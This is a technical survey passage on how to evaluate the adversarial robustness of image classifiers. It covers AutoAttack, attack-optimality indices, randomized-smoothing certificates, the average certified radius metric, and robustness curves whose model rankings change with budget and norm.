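*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects to the then-common practice of treating five signs that often accompany obfuscated gradients as a sufficient test for obfuscation. The five signs don't cover every case, so a defence that injects random noise can show none of them and still appear robust only because its gradients are obfuscated.

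### Accuracy against attack effort

The doubling check compares two points on a longer curve. Dong and colleagues fix the perturbation budget, at 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, and plot accuracy against the number of iterations or queries. If accuracy is still falling at the end of the curve, the attack needed more iterations or queries, and the last value overstates robustness. If the curve has levelled off, running the same attack for longer probably won't lower accuracy further, but a different attack might.

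This curve also shows how much work an attacker has to do, which matters most when the model's owner can limit queries. Dong and colleagues found pairs of models whose ranking depended on the number of attack iterations, so a test that stops early may favour a model that is slower to break but no more robust.

Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, argue that slower or harder attacks can reflect a real benefit from a defence. A defence that removed 99% of the dangerous changes around every image would still have zero robust accuracy, like a model with no defence. To detect partial success, they confine PGD to a small region of the allowed changes around a random direction and widen the region until the attack succeeds. The larger the region has to be, the rarer the adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, most of the broken defences they tested had made adversarial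 examples harder to find but no rarer.

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded the time to failure, which is the step at which PGD first made a small network misclassify a given picture of clothing. The share of images not yet misclassified at each step gives nearly the same information as Dong and colleagues' second curve. Durgule compared two networks adversarially trained at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Time to failure separated them better than the average loss during the attack did. Their loss curves were similar, although robust accuracy at 0.2 was 8.35% for one network and 68.24% for the other.

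That contrast is weaker than it looks, because Durgule recorded the losses at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks had similar robust accuracies (72.98% and 75.26%) and one would expect similar loss curves. The study covers one dataset and one small network design.

### AutoAttack

Running one attack for longer doesn't help if the attack is unsuited to the model. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks that tend to fail for different reasons, and fixed all the settings so evaluators have nothing to tune.

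- **APGD on cross-entropy** is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or when the best loss has stalled. After each halving it restarts from the best point so far. It runs once, for 100 iterations.
- **Targeted APGD on the DLR loss** aims at each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn, with 100 iterations for each.
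- **Targeted FAB** is a minimum-norm attack that also tries nine classes. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced it, attributes its resistance to gradient masking to the fact that it has no step size and ignores the scale of the scores.
- **Square Attack** uses random search and no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) deals with the scaling problem. With z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ as the highest and third-highest scores, its untargeted form is

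DLR = −(z_y − the highest score of any wrong class) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Multiplying all the scores by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by 100, so the loss doesn't change. The targeted form replaces the highest wrong-class score with the target class's score and adjusts the denominator.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the exception, the two results differed by 0.03 points, and the model's developers had used PGD with 180 restarts. The table shows how much robust accuracy can differ between AutoAttack's four attacks. It names each CIFAR-10 model after the first author of the paper that proposed it. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for every model except Xiao, for which it is 0.031.

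| Model | Clean | Reported robust | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Wang | 92.80% | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Chan | 93.79% | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
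| Pang | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

On the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, the results of the three gradient-based attacks agree to within half a percentage point, and Square Attack does worse, as expected. On Xiao's model, FAB found no adversarial examples and Square Attack did better than every gradient-based attack, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. The accuracy of Pang's model was 89.48% under the attack using cross-entropy loss and 0% under the attack using the DLR loss.

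The last column counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it. Let cₐ(xᵢ) be 1 if the model still classifies image i correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise. Then

(1/N) · Σᵢ minₐ cₐ(xᵢ) ≤ minₐ (1/N) · Σᵢ cₐ(xᵢ)

The left side takes the worst result for each image, and the right side takes the accuracy under the single best attack. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed change, so one successful attack is enough to rule it out. On Wang's model, the best single attack reduces accuracy to 31.19%, but the four together reduce it to 29.35%, because some images are misclassified only under one of the weaker attacks. Taking the worst result for each image also makes it possible to rank two models when one does better against attack X and the other against attack Y.

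Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. It shouldn't be the only test, as the 61.8% robust accuracy it gave for ensemble everything everywhere shows. AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, so it can't remove a component like CrossMax.

### The attack frontier and the Attack Optimality Index

AutoAttack gives no indication of how much further a better search might go. AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, compares each attack with the best result that a large pool of attacks found together. For each image x, the pool's distance is the smallest one that any attack a in the pool found:

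d_pool(x) = minₐ dₐ(x)

The curve drawn from these distances is the attack frontier, the lowest upper bound that the pool can provide. To measure how close one attack comes to it, let ε₀ be the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and take the area under the attack's own curve up to that point:

AUREC(a) = ∫ Rₐ(ε) dε, from 0 to ε₀

AOI(a) = [R(0)·ε₀ − AUREC(a)] / [R(0)·ε₀ − AUREC(pool)]

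R(0) is clean accuracy, so R(0)·ε₀ is the area that would remain if the attack always failed. The Attack Optimality Index (AOI) is therefore the area the attack removed divided by the area the whole pool removed. Cinà and colleagues call this local optimality, and Scionis and colleagues call it AOI. Both groups then average it over models.

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, attack P finds distances of 2, 4, 6 and 10, and attack Q finds 3, 4, 5 and 8. The pool takes the smaller distance for each image, giving 2, 4, 5 and 8, so ε₀ is 8. The area under a curve up to ε₀ is the average distance after any value above 8 is reduced to 8. This is 5 for each attack and 4.75 for the pool. Each attack therefore has an AOI of (8 − 5)/(8 − 4.75), or 92%, while the two together reach 100%.

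The index can reveal faulty attack code as well as weak methods. The attack scores in the previous section were averages of this index, and the same attack scored 90.9% in one library's version and about 26% in another's. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) cites that gap as a reason to check attack code before relying on it, since the weaker version would give a much higher curve for the same model.

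An AOI of 100% means only that no attack in the pool did better. If the true distances in the example were all 1, neither P's score nor Q's would change. The AttackBench pool contains 102 attack implementations, which makes it less likely that the best distances found are far from the true ones, but many of the implementations are versions of the same 20 attacks and all of them use gradients.

### Attack ensembles against AutoAttack

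In 2026, Scionis and colleagues used the index to build new combinations of attacks. They attacked 30 adversarially trained models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each. Their pool had seven minimum-norm attacks. Most had random restarts, and all had extra runs aimed at the nine most likely wrong classes. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries per image.

A greedy procedure then chose a combination of attacks for each norm. It started with no attacks and repeatedly added a new run or extended one already chosen, picking the option that raised the average AOI most per added query. Scionis and colleagues saved the result at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They chose the combinations on 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13, where the average AOI differed by less than 0.4 points from the average on the first 17.

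The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models. The standard ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets are 12, 0.5 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 40, 3 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Norm | Models with equal or higher AOI | Models with equal or lower robust accuracy at the standard budget | Mean difference in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | −0.6 |
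| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | −1.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | +0.2 |

A negative difference means the ensemble broke more images than AutoAttack. The largest gap was on an ImageNet model trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. At an ℓ2 budget of 3, its robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack, 16.8% under the 4,000-query ensemble and 15.5% under the 12,000-query one. About a quarter of the images that survived AutoAttack could therefore still be broken. Most of the ℓ2 advantage comes from ImageNet, where the five held-out models average 2.9 points lower robust accuracy under the ensemble than under AutoAttack, compared with 0.7 points for the eight CIFAR-10 models.

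Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average at the standard budget, and its largest lead was 0.9 points. Scionis and colleagues suggest that attacks for this norm have little room to improve because researchers have worked on it most. They also chose their ensembles for whole curves, which puts the ensembles at some disadvantage at any single budget. The AOI comparison instead puts AutoAttack at a disadvantage, because its curves come from ten budgets joined by straight lines. The ℓ∞ differences in AOI, mostly a few tenths of a point or less, are therefore too small to mean much.

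The attacks also use different numbers of queries per image. AutoAttack averaged from 192 to 7,006 queries on the held-out models, depending on the model and norm. More queries alone don't explain the ℓ2 result, since the 4,000-query ensemble already did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models, including several on which AutoAttack used more than 6,000 queries.

Scionis and colleagues propose using the low-query ensemble to reject weak models early. If a new model's curve at 4,000 queries lies below an established model's curve at 12,000, the full test would give the same order, because further queries can only lower the new curve. In their example, a CIFAR-10 model trained against three norms at once falls below the best ℓ∞ model at every ℓ∞ budget after a third of the queries. This shortcut predicts only the result of the full test. The established model's curve is also an upper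 bound, so a stronger attack could lower it and reverse the order.

The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure their gradients. On Xiao's model, Square Attack reduced robust accuracy to 20.44%, while the best gradient-based part of AutoAttack reduced it only to 32.34%. On a model like that, the pool could miss many breakable images while its ensembles scored close to 100% on the AOI. For an unfamiliar defence, an evaluator should add at least one gradient-free attack and one built for that defence. The frontier requires only a distance for each image, so adding them doesn't change the formulas.

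## Certified accuracy curves

A certificate is a proof that no change up to a given size can alter a model's answer on a particular image. If the answer is also correct, the image counts towards robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images with both a correct answer and a certificate, so it is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

Write rᵢ for the certified radius of image i, the size up to which the proof holds, and set it to 0 if the model misclassifies the image or the proof fails. With dᵢ for the true distance and d̂ᵢ for the distance an attack found, rᵢ ≤ dᵢ ≤ d̂ᵢ. Counting the images whose value exceeds ε gives three curves in the same order:

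C(ε) ≤ R(ε) ≤ R̂(ε)

Suppose a model still classifies 500 of 1,000 images correctly under attack, and a verifier certifies 300 of them. True robust accuracy is then between 30% and 50%. The other 200 images are undecided, because the attack failed on them but the verifier could not certify them. They account for the 20-point gap between the bounds, which a better attack or a better proof can narrow.

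### What a wide gap means

Interval bound propagation is a simple way to certify an image. It replaces each pixel value v with the interval from v − ε to v + ε and calculates the range of each layer's possible outputs. It certifies the image if the lowest score in the correct class's range is above the highest score in every other class's range. The ranges get looser at each layer because they include combinations of values that no single image produces, so the method can fail to certify a safe image. Slower verifiers split the problem into cases until they reach an answer, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially.

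Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compare two networks of the same seven-layer design on CIFAR-10. They trained the first with PGD and used a method called AD-CERT to train the second to imitate the first while keeping its own intervals narrow. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the second network has 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified accuracy, so fewer than 1% of images withstand the attack without being certified.

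The first network has 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images within a 1,000-second limit. Melis and colleagues list its certified accuracy as roughly zero. Ten images is a small sample, and the verifier could have failed on all of them even if it can certify up to about a quarter of images overall. The wide gap between the two accuracies reflects how hard the network is to analyse rather than any fragility.

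### Randomized smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) turn any classifier f into a "smoothed" classifier g without analysing the network's layers. For each input, g returns the class that f outputs most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every pixel. The certificate applies to g, not to f, and covers changes measured in ℓ2.

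Let p be the probability that f gives its most common answer on a noisy copy of the image. Cohen and colleagues prove that g's answer stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 size below

certified radius = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. An attacker who shifts the image by δ also shifts all its noisy copies by δ, which moves some of them into regions where f answers differently. Among all classifiers with the same p, the worst case is one with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the shift. For that classifier, the probability of the original answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). It stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), and a class with more than half the copies is still the most common.

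Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common class.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that class.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on p from the count, with at most a 0.1% chance (α = 0.001) that the bound is too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, put it into the formula and return the radius. Otherwise, return no certificate.

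With σ = 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. A bound of 0.99 gives 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same class, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius is about 0.63.

Each certificate from smoothing has a small chance of being wrong, so the resulting certified accuracy is a lower bound only with high probability. Cohen and colleagues give a correction that would reduce a certified accuracy of 42% on 10,000 images to about 41.8% at 99.9% confidence.

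The certified radius can also be much smaller than the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier on images with a certified radius R. They found adversarial examples within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%. For the other 47%, either the true distance is more than 2R or the attack missed a closer adversarial example.

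Part of the difference comes from the formula, which treats all the wrong classes as one. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) discusses the fuller version, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is the probability of the second most common class. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, it gives a radius of 0.38 instead of 0.13. Cohen and colleagues chose the simpler formula because they found that most of the remaining copies usually go to one class, which makes the two results nearly equal.

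### Why the curve drops to zero at 3.8σ

Suppose f gives the same answer on all 100,000 noisy copies. The true p may be 1, but the sample can't establish that. The lower confidence bound is the value of p at which 100,000 identical answers would have a probability of only 0.001:

pⁿ = α, so p = α^(1/n) = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, no image can have a certified radius above 3.8σ, even if the classifier always gives the same answer. The certified accuracy curve therefore falls to zero at about 0.95 for σ = 0.25, 1.9 for σ = 0.5 and 3.8 for σ = 1. This drop results from sampling and isn't evidence that adversarial examples exist beyond that radius.

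The largest radius that can be certified grows very slowly with the number of samples. By the same formula, a radius of 4σ needs about 218,000 identical answers, and 5σ needs about 24 million. With the usual 100,000 samples, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image and certified only 500 images. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify all 50,000 ImageNet test images this way at more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

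### Curves at several noise levels

Cohen and colleagues trained a separate CIFAR-10 network for each σ, using images with that amount of noise. The table gives certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius, and the radius 0 column shows the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy.

| σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
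| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

More noise lowers clean accuracy, because it hides detail that the network uses, but it lets the procedure certify larger radii. The curves for different noise levels therefore cross. Compared with the classifier with σ = 0.5, the one with σ = 0.25 is 11 points more accurate on clean images, but its certified accuracy is one point lower at radius 0.5, and it has no certificates at radius 1. *CEAR* (2026), which smooths ensembles of networks, still finds this trade-off.

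Some crossings may come only from the sampling limit. On ImageNet, the classifier with σ = 0.5 leads the one with σ = 1 at radii 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with certified accuracies of 57%, 46%, 37% and 29% against 44%, 38%, 33% and 26%. At radius 2, the σ = 1 classifier has 19% and the σ = 0.5 classifier has 0%, because that radius is beyond the latter's sampling limit of 1.9. With more samples, the σ = 0.5 classifier might keep its lead to a larger radius.

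Curves became routine earlier in randomized smoothing than in attack-based evaluation of image classifiers, probably because smoothing gives a certified radius for each image. One run therefore produces the whole curve, whereas a run of PGD or AutoAttack tests each image at only one budget. The choice of σ also makes it obvious that reporting accuracy at a single radius is inadequate. Curves have not become routine with verifiers that check one budget at a time. Melis and colleagues, for example, report certified accuracy at only one or two budgets per dataset.

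Plotting certified and attacked curves together can also show which of two models is more robust. If model A's certified accuracy is higher than model B's accuracy under attack at the same budget, A is more robust at that budget, and no future attack or proof can change that. For example, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reports certified accuracies for its models that were higher than the accuracies of Cohen and colleagues' models under attack.

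### The average certified radius

Many papers on smoothing summarize the curve by the average certified radius (ACR), the mean of rᵢ over all test images, with misclassified images counted as 0. ACR equals the area under the certified accuracy curve. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should stop using ACR.

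Sun and colleagues first prove that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily large ACR. A classifier that always predicts "cat" does so on every noisy copy, so its certified radius on images of cats grows without limit as more copies are sampled. They compare such a classifier with a much better one, on two equally common classes with σ = 1. The better one is correct on 90% of the noisy copies of every image.

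| Noisy copies per image | ACR, always the same answer | ACR, 90% correct on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking reverses twice as the number of samples increases, and the useless classifier stays ahead beyond 200 samples. At the usual 100,000 samples, it would score about 1.9 despite its clean accuracy of 50%, while the other classifier would score about 1.3 with a clean accuracy of 100%.

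The cause is the shape of Φ⁻¹, which rises steeply near 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about 0.7σ to its radius, roughly as much as raising p from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Raising it from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing. Sun and colleagues found this bias in trained models too. The table shows CIFAR-10 classifiers at σ = 1. The first was trained in the standard way on noisy images, and MACER and CAT-RS are newer methods.

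| Training | ACR | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| MACER | 0.760 | 39.5% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 23.8% | 18.6% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 24.9% | 19.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 25.6% | 20.6% |

MACER's ACR is 42% higher than plain training's, but its clean accuracy is 12 points lower. Sun and colleagues designed the method in the last row to exploit the metric. It discards training images that are hard for the network to classify (42% of them at this noise level), trains more often on the easiest ones and searches for noise that still causes errors on them. It had the highest ACR at all three noise levels they tested on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a simplified version achieved 85% to 97% of the best method's gain over plain training.

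They also surveyed 13 papers from leading conferences. Ten adapted the network and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on average certified radius (ACR), although their certified accuracy was not higher at every radius.

The evidence that ACR can mislead is strong, but a higher ACR doesn't always come at the expense of hard images. In Sun and colleagues' tests at σ = 0.5, discarding hard images without the other two changes raised certified accuracy at every radius, including clean accuracy, which rose from 65.7% to 68.4%. They acknowledge the newer methods made real progress at large radii. There seems to be no published rebuttal, and papers such as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) still report ACR alongside certified accuracy at each radius.

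Sun and colleagues suggest two replacements. The first is the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ. This shows what a training method can achieve, but the curve combines several models, and no single model matches it at every radius. The second is the distribution of p over the test images, measured with many samples. Readers can use it to calculate the certified accuracy curve for any number of samples without running the model again. For their σ = 1 model, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 would fall from 36.5% to 31.6% with only 100 samples and α = 0.01.

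### The best certified results beside attack results

The table compares recent certified results on CIFAR-10 with accuracy under attack at the same or a similar budget. SortNet, an older specialized design, has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' comparison. LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) limits how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. If the correct class has a large enough lead, the prediction is therefore certain to stay the same within a given radius, and no sampling is needed to establish this.

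| Budget | Model | Clean | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% |
| ℓ∞ 2/255 | PGD-trained, same design | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% | – |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | Top RobustBench entry | 93.68% | – | 73.71% |
| ℓ2 108/255 (0.42) | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% | – |
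| ℓ2 0.5 | Smoothing, Sun and colleagues, σ = 0.25 | 76.6% | 59.3% | – |
| ℓ2 0.5 | Mean of 20 RobustBench models | 91.79% | – | 76.36% |

At 8/255, the best certified accuracy is 33 points below the best accuracy under attack. These figures come from different models, so the difference doesn't measure the share of images that are neither certified nor broken by an attack. A better verifier could add less than one point to AD-CERT's result, because AutoAttack has already broken nearly all the images that lack a certificate. The larger obstacle is that easily certified networks at this budget are much less accurate, even on clean images. The top RobustBench entry's 73.71% accuracy under attack has no comparable lower bound.

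On ImageNet, LipNeXt has 22.4% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1, with 41.0% clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained another version for a radius of 36/255, which reached 41.2% certified and 57.0% clean accuracy. Smoothing reached 37% at radius 1 in 2019, but its certificates hold only with high probability. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) finds that the strongest certified results in its ImageNet comparison come from methods that use diffusion models, image generators that can remove noise. Its own method is less accurate in that comparison but runs 9 to 12 times faster.

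## When curves cross and rankings change

If two robust accuracy curves never cross, the same model is ahead at every budget, and a test at one budget is enough to rank the two models. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the budget used, as it does for models A and B in the ten-image example. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 gave results at a single budget and five at a few. Only five covered a wide range, and three of those were about randomized smoothing, which produces a whole curve anyway.

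### How often two models can swap places

Risse and colleagues prove that the order of two models at some budgets places no restriction on their order at others:

*For any two finite sets of budgets with no budget in common, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every budget in one set and the second is more robust at every budget in the other.*

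The proof uses inputs that are single numbers. Suppose we want classifier A to lead at budgets 1 and 3, and classifier B at budgets 2 and 4. A assigns class 1 to every number from −4 upwards, and B to every number from +4 upwards. Four inputs belong to class 0, two at −5.5 and two at −7.5. Six belong to class 1, one at 4.5, two at 6.5 and three at 20. Both classifiers label all ten correctly. A's boundary is 1.5 away from two inputs and 3.5 from two more, while B's is 0.5 from one input and 2.5 from two. All other distances are larger than 4.

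| Budget | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Classifier B | 100% | 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% |

The two models switch rank three times, but the lead is never more than ten points. Accuracy can only fall as attacks get stronger, so each reversal requires the leading model to lose accuracy, and two models can't swap large leads many times. In the general proof, the lead is 1/(4n + 1) when each set has n budgets. The theorem doesn't show how often the curves of real models cross.

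### Crossings in trained networks

Risse and colleagues attacked small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained and published. The table gives the networks' robust error under ℓ∞ attacks. Robust error is one minus robust accuracy, so lower is better.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
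| KW | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| MMR with adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| MMR-UNIV | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

KW, a method by Wong and Kolter, minimizes a provable upper bound on the loss under attack. The MMR methods push the decision boundary away from the training images, and MMR-UNIV does so for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ at once. Adversarial training is the best method at 1/255, 5 points ahead of KW. It falls 11 points behind KW at 4/255 and 19 points behind at 8/255, where it is the worst of the four robust methods. All three budgets are in the typical range for CIFAR-10 papers, so researchers who tested only at 1/255 would recommend adversarial training, while those who tested only at 4/255 or 8/255 would recommend KW.

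The curves of networks that differ only in their training budget also cross. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each at a different ℓ∞ budget, and attacked them all with 20-step PGD.

| Training budget | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
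| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

All ten pairs of these networks swap order somewhere between 0 and 8/255. At every test budget except 4/255, the best network is the one trained at that budget. At 4/255, the network trained at 8/255 is ahead by 0.2 points.

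The accuracy curves of two training methods can also cross when both methods train with the same budget. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested a variant of adversarial training that leaves the most important parts of each training image untouched. Both the variant and the standard method trained at 8/255. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the variant was more accurate at 1/255 (81.26% versus 80.07%), level with the standard method at 2/255, and less accurate at 8/255 (36.50% versus 45.52%).

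Liang, Liang and colleagues, in *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, suggest reading the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy in the same way. Clean accuracy is the curve's value at budget zero, so an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one are best at different budgets.

Measured curves are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and an attack that suits one network better than another can produce a crossing that isn't real. Some crossings are certain, however. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard is 41 points more accurate on clean images than AD-CERT, the network trained for certification. At 8/255, the ordinary network's robust accuracy is zero while AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 35.84%, so their true curves must cross, even if better attacks or proofs are found.

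### A bend at the training budget

The slope of a curve at a given budget shows how many images are about that far from the decision boundary. Adversarial training at a budget ε penalizes errors within ε of a training image, so moving the boundary out to just past ε lowers the training loss a lot, and moving it further lowers the loss much less. If many images end up at distances slightly above ε, the curve will be fairly flat up to ε and steep just after it.

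Risse and colleagues found a change of slope like this in two networks trained with MMR and adversarial training, one on MNIST and one on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Both bends were close to the training budget of 0.1. Risse and colleagues suggest that the bends could be a sign of overfitting to that budget. They don't mention a similar bend in the networks they tested on traffic signs and CIFAR-10.

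Suppose two networks both have 80% robust accuracy at attack strength 0.1, their training budget, but at 0.12 one has 75% and the other 30%. Raising the strength from 0.1 to 0.12 doesn't change which digit an image shows, so the second network has fitted the training budget more than it has learned to recognize digits. Testing only at 0.1 would rank the networks equal and hide this overfitting. Plotting the curve would reveal it, though not prevent it.

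### How much leaderboard rankings move

Scionis and colleagues, who built the attack ensembles for measuring whole curves, also used AutoAttack to rank their 30 models at ten budgets. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places in the ranking as the budget varied. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two places.

The CIFAR-10 result probably overstates how unstable a real leaderboard is. Only four of the 20 models had been trained for ℓ2, while 12 had been trained for ℓ∞ and the rest for other norms or combinations. RobustBench evaluates models under the kind of attack they were trained to resist. Seven of the models also have robust accuracies between 62.2% and 66.7% at the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so a change of a few points can move a model six places. The mismatch between training and attack doesn't affect the ImageNet result, because all ten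 models were trained for ℓ∞, but three of them are within one point of each other at 4/255.

Rankings could also change mostly at budgets below the standard one. Scionis and colleagues report only one pair of models whose ℓ∞ curves cross above the standard budget. On ImageNet at 4/255, one model has 54.1% robust accuracy and the other 45.3%, but the second is ahead at larger budgets. If such crossings are rare, the standard ℓ∞ ranking is a good guide to rankings at larger budgets and a poorer one at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy has more influence.

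However, their other results suggest that more than one pair crosses there. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the model they label C6 has 66.7% robust accuracy and C4 has 67.9%. Yet the area under C6's whole curve is about 5% larger, so C6 must be ahead at some budget. About two thirds of the images break only at budgets above 8/255, so much of the area is in that range, and the crossing probably is too.

### How the norm changes the ranking

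For a linear classifier, as Göpfert and colleagues proved, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve. It might seem to follow that the norm can't affect which of two linear classifiers is better. But each classifier has its own stretching factor, so two curves that don't cross in one norm can cross in another. Risse and colleagues extend the result to all the ℓp norms with p of at least 1:

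R for ℓₚ at budget ε = R for ℓᵣ at budget c·ε, where c = ‖w‖ₚ′ / ‖w‖ᵣ′, p′ = p/(p − 1) and r′ = r/(r − 1)

Here w is the list of weights. For p = ∞, p′ is 1, and for p = 1, p′ is ∞. For ℓ∞ and ℓ2, c is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. The two classifiers that tie at 95% clean accuracy have values of c of 1 and 100, so their curves cross at an ℓ2 budget of 1. Under ℓ∞, the strong-feature classifier stays ahead until the averaging classifier's robust accuracy reaches zero.

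With networks, the shape of the curve can also change. Risse and colleagues compared MMR-UNIV with a network trained with MMR and adversarial training for an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. MMR-UNIV was more robust at that budget, but the ℓ2-trained network was more robust at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 models, and their results show how large the effect can be. The table gives the ranks of five of these models under each norm, based on an index that covers the whole curve.

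| Model | Training norm | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

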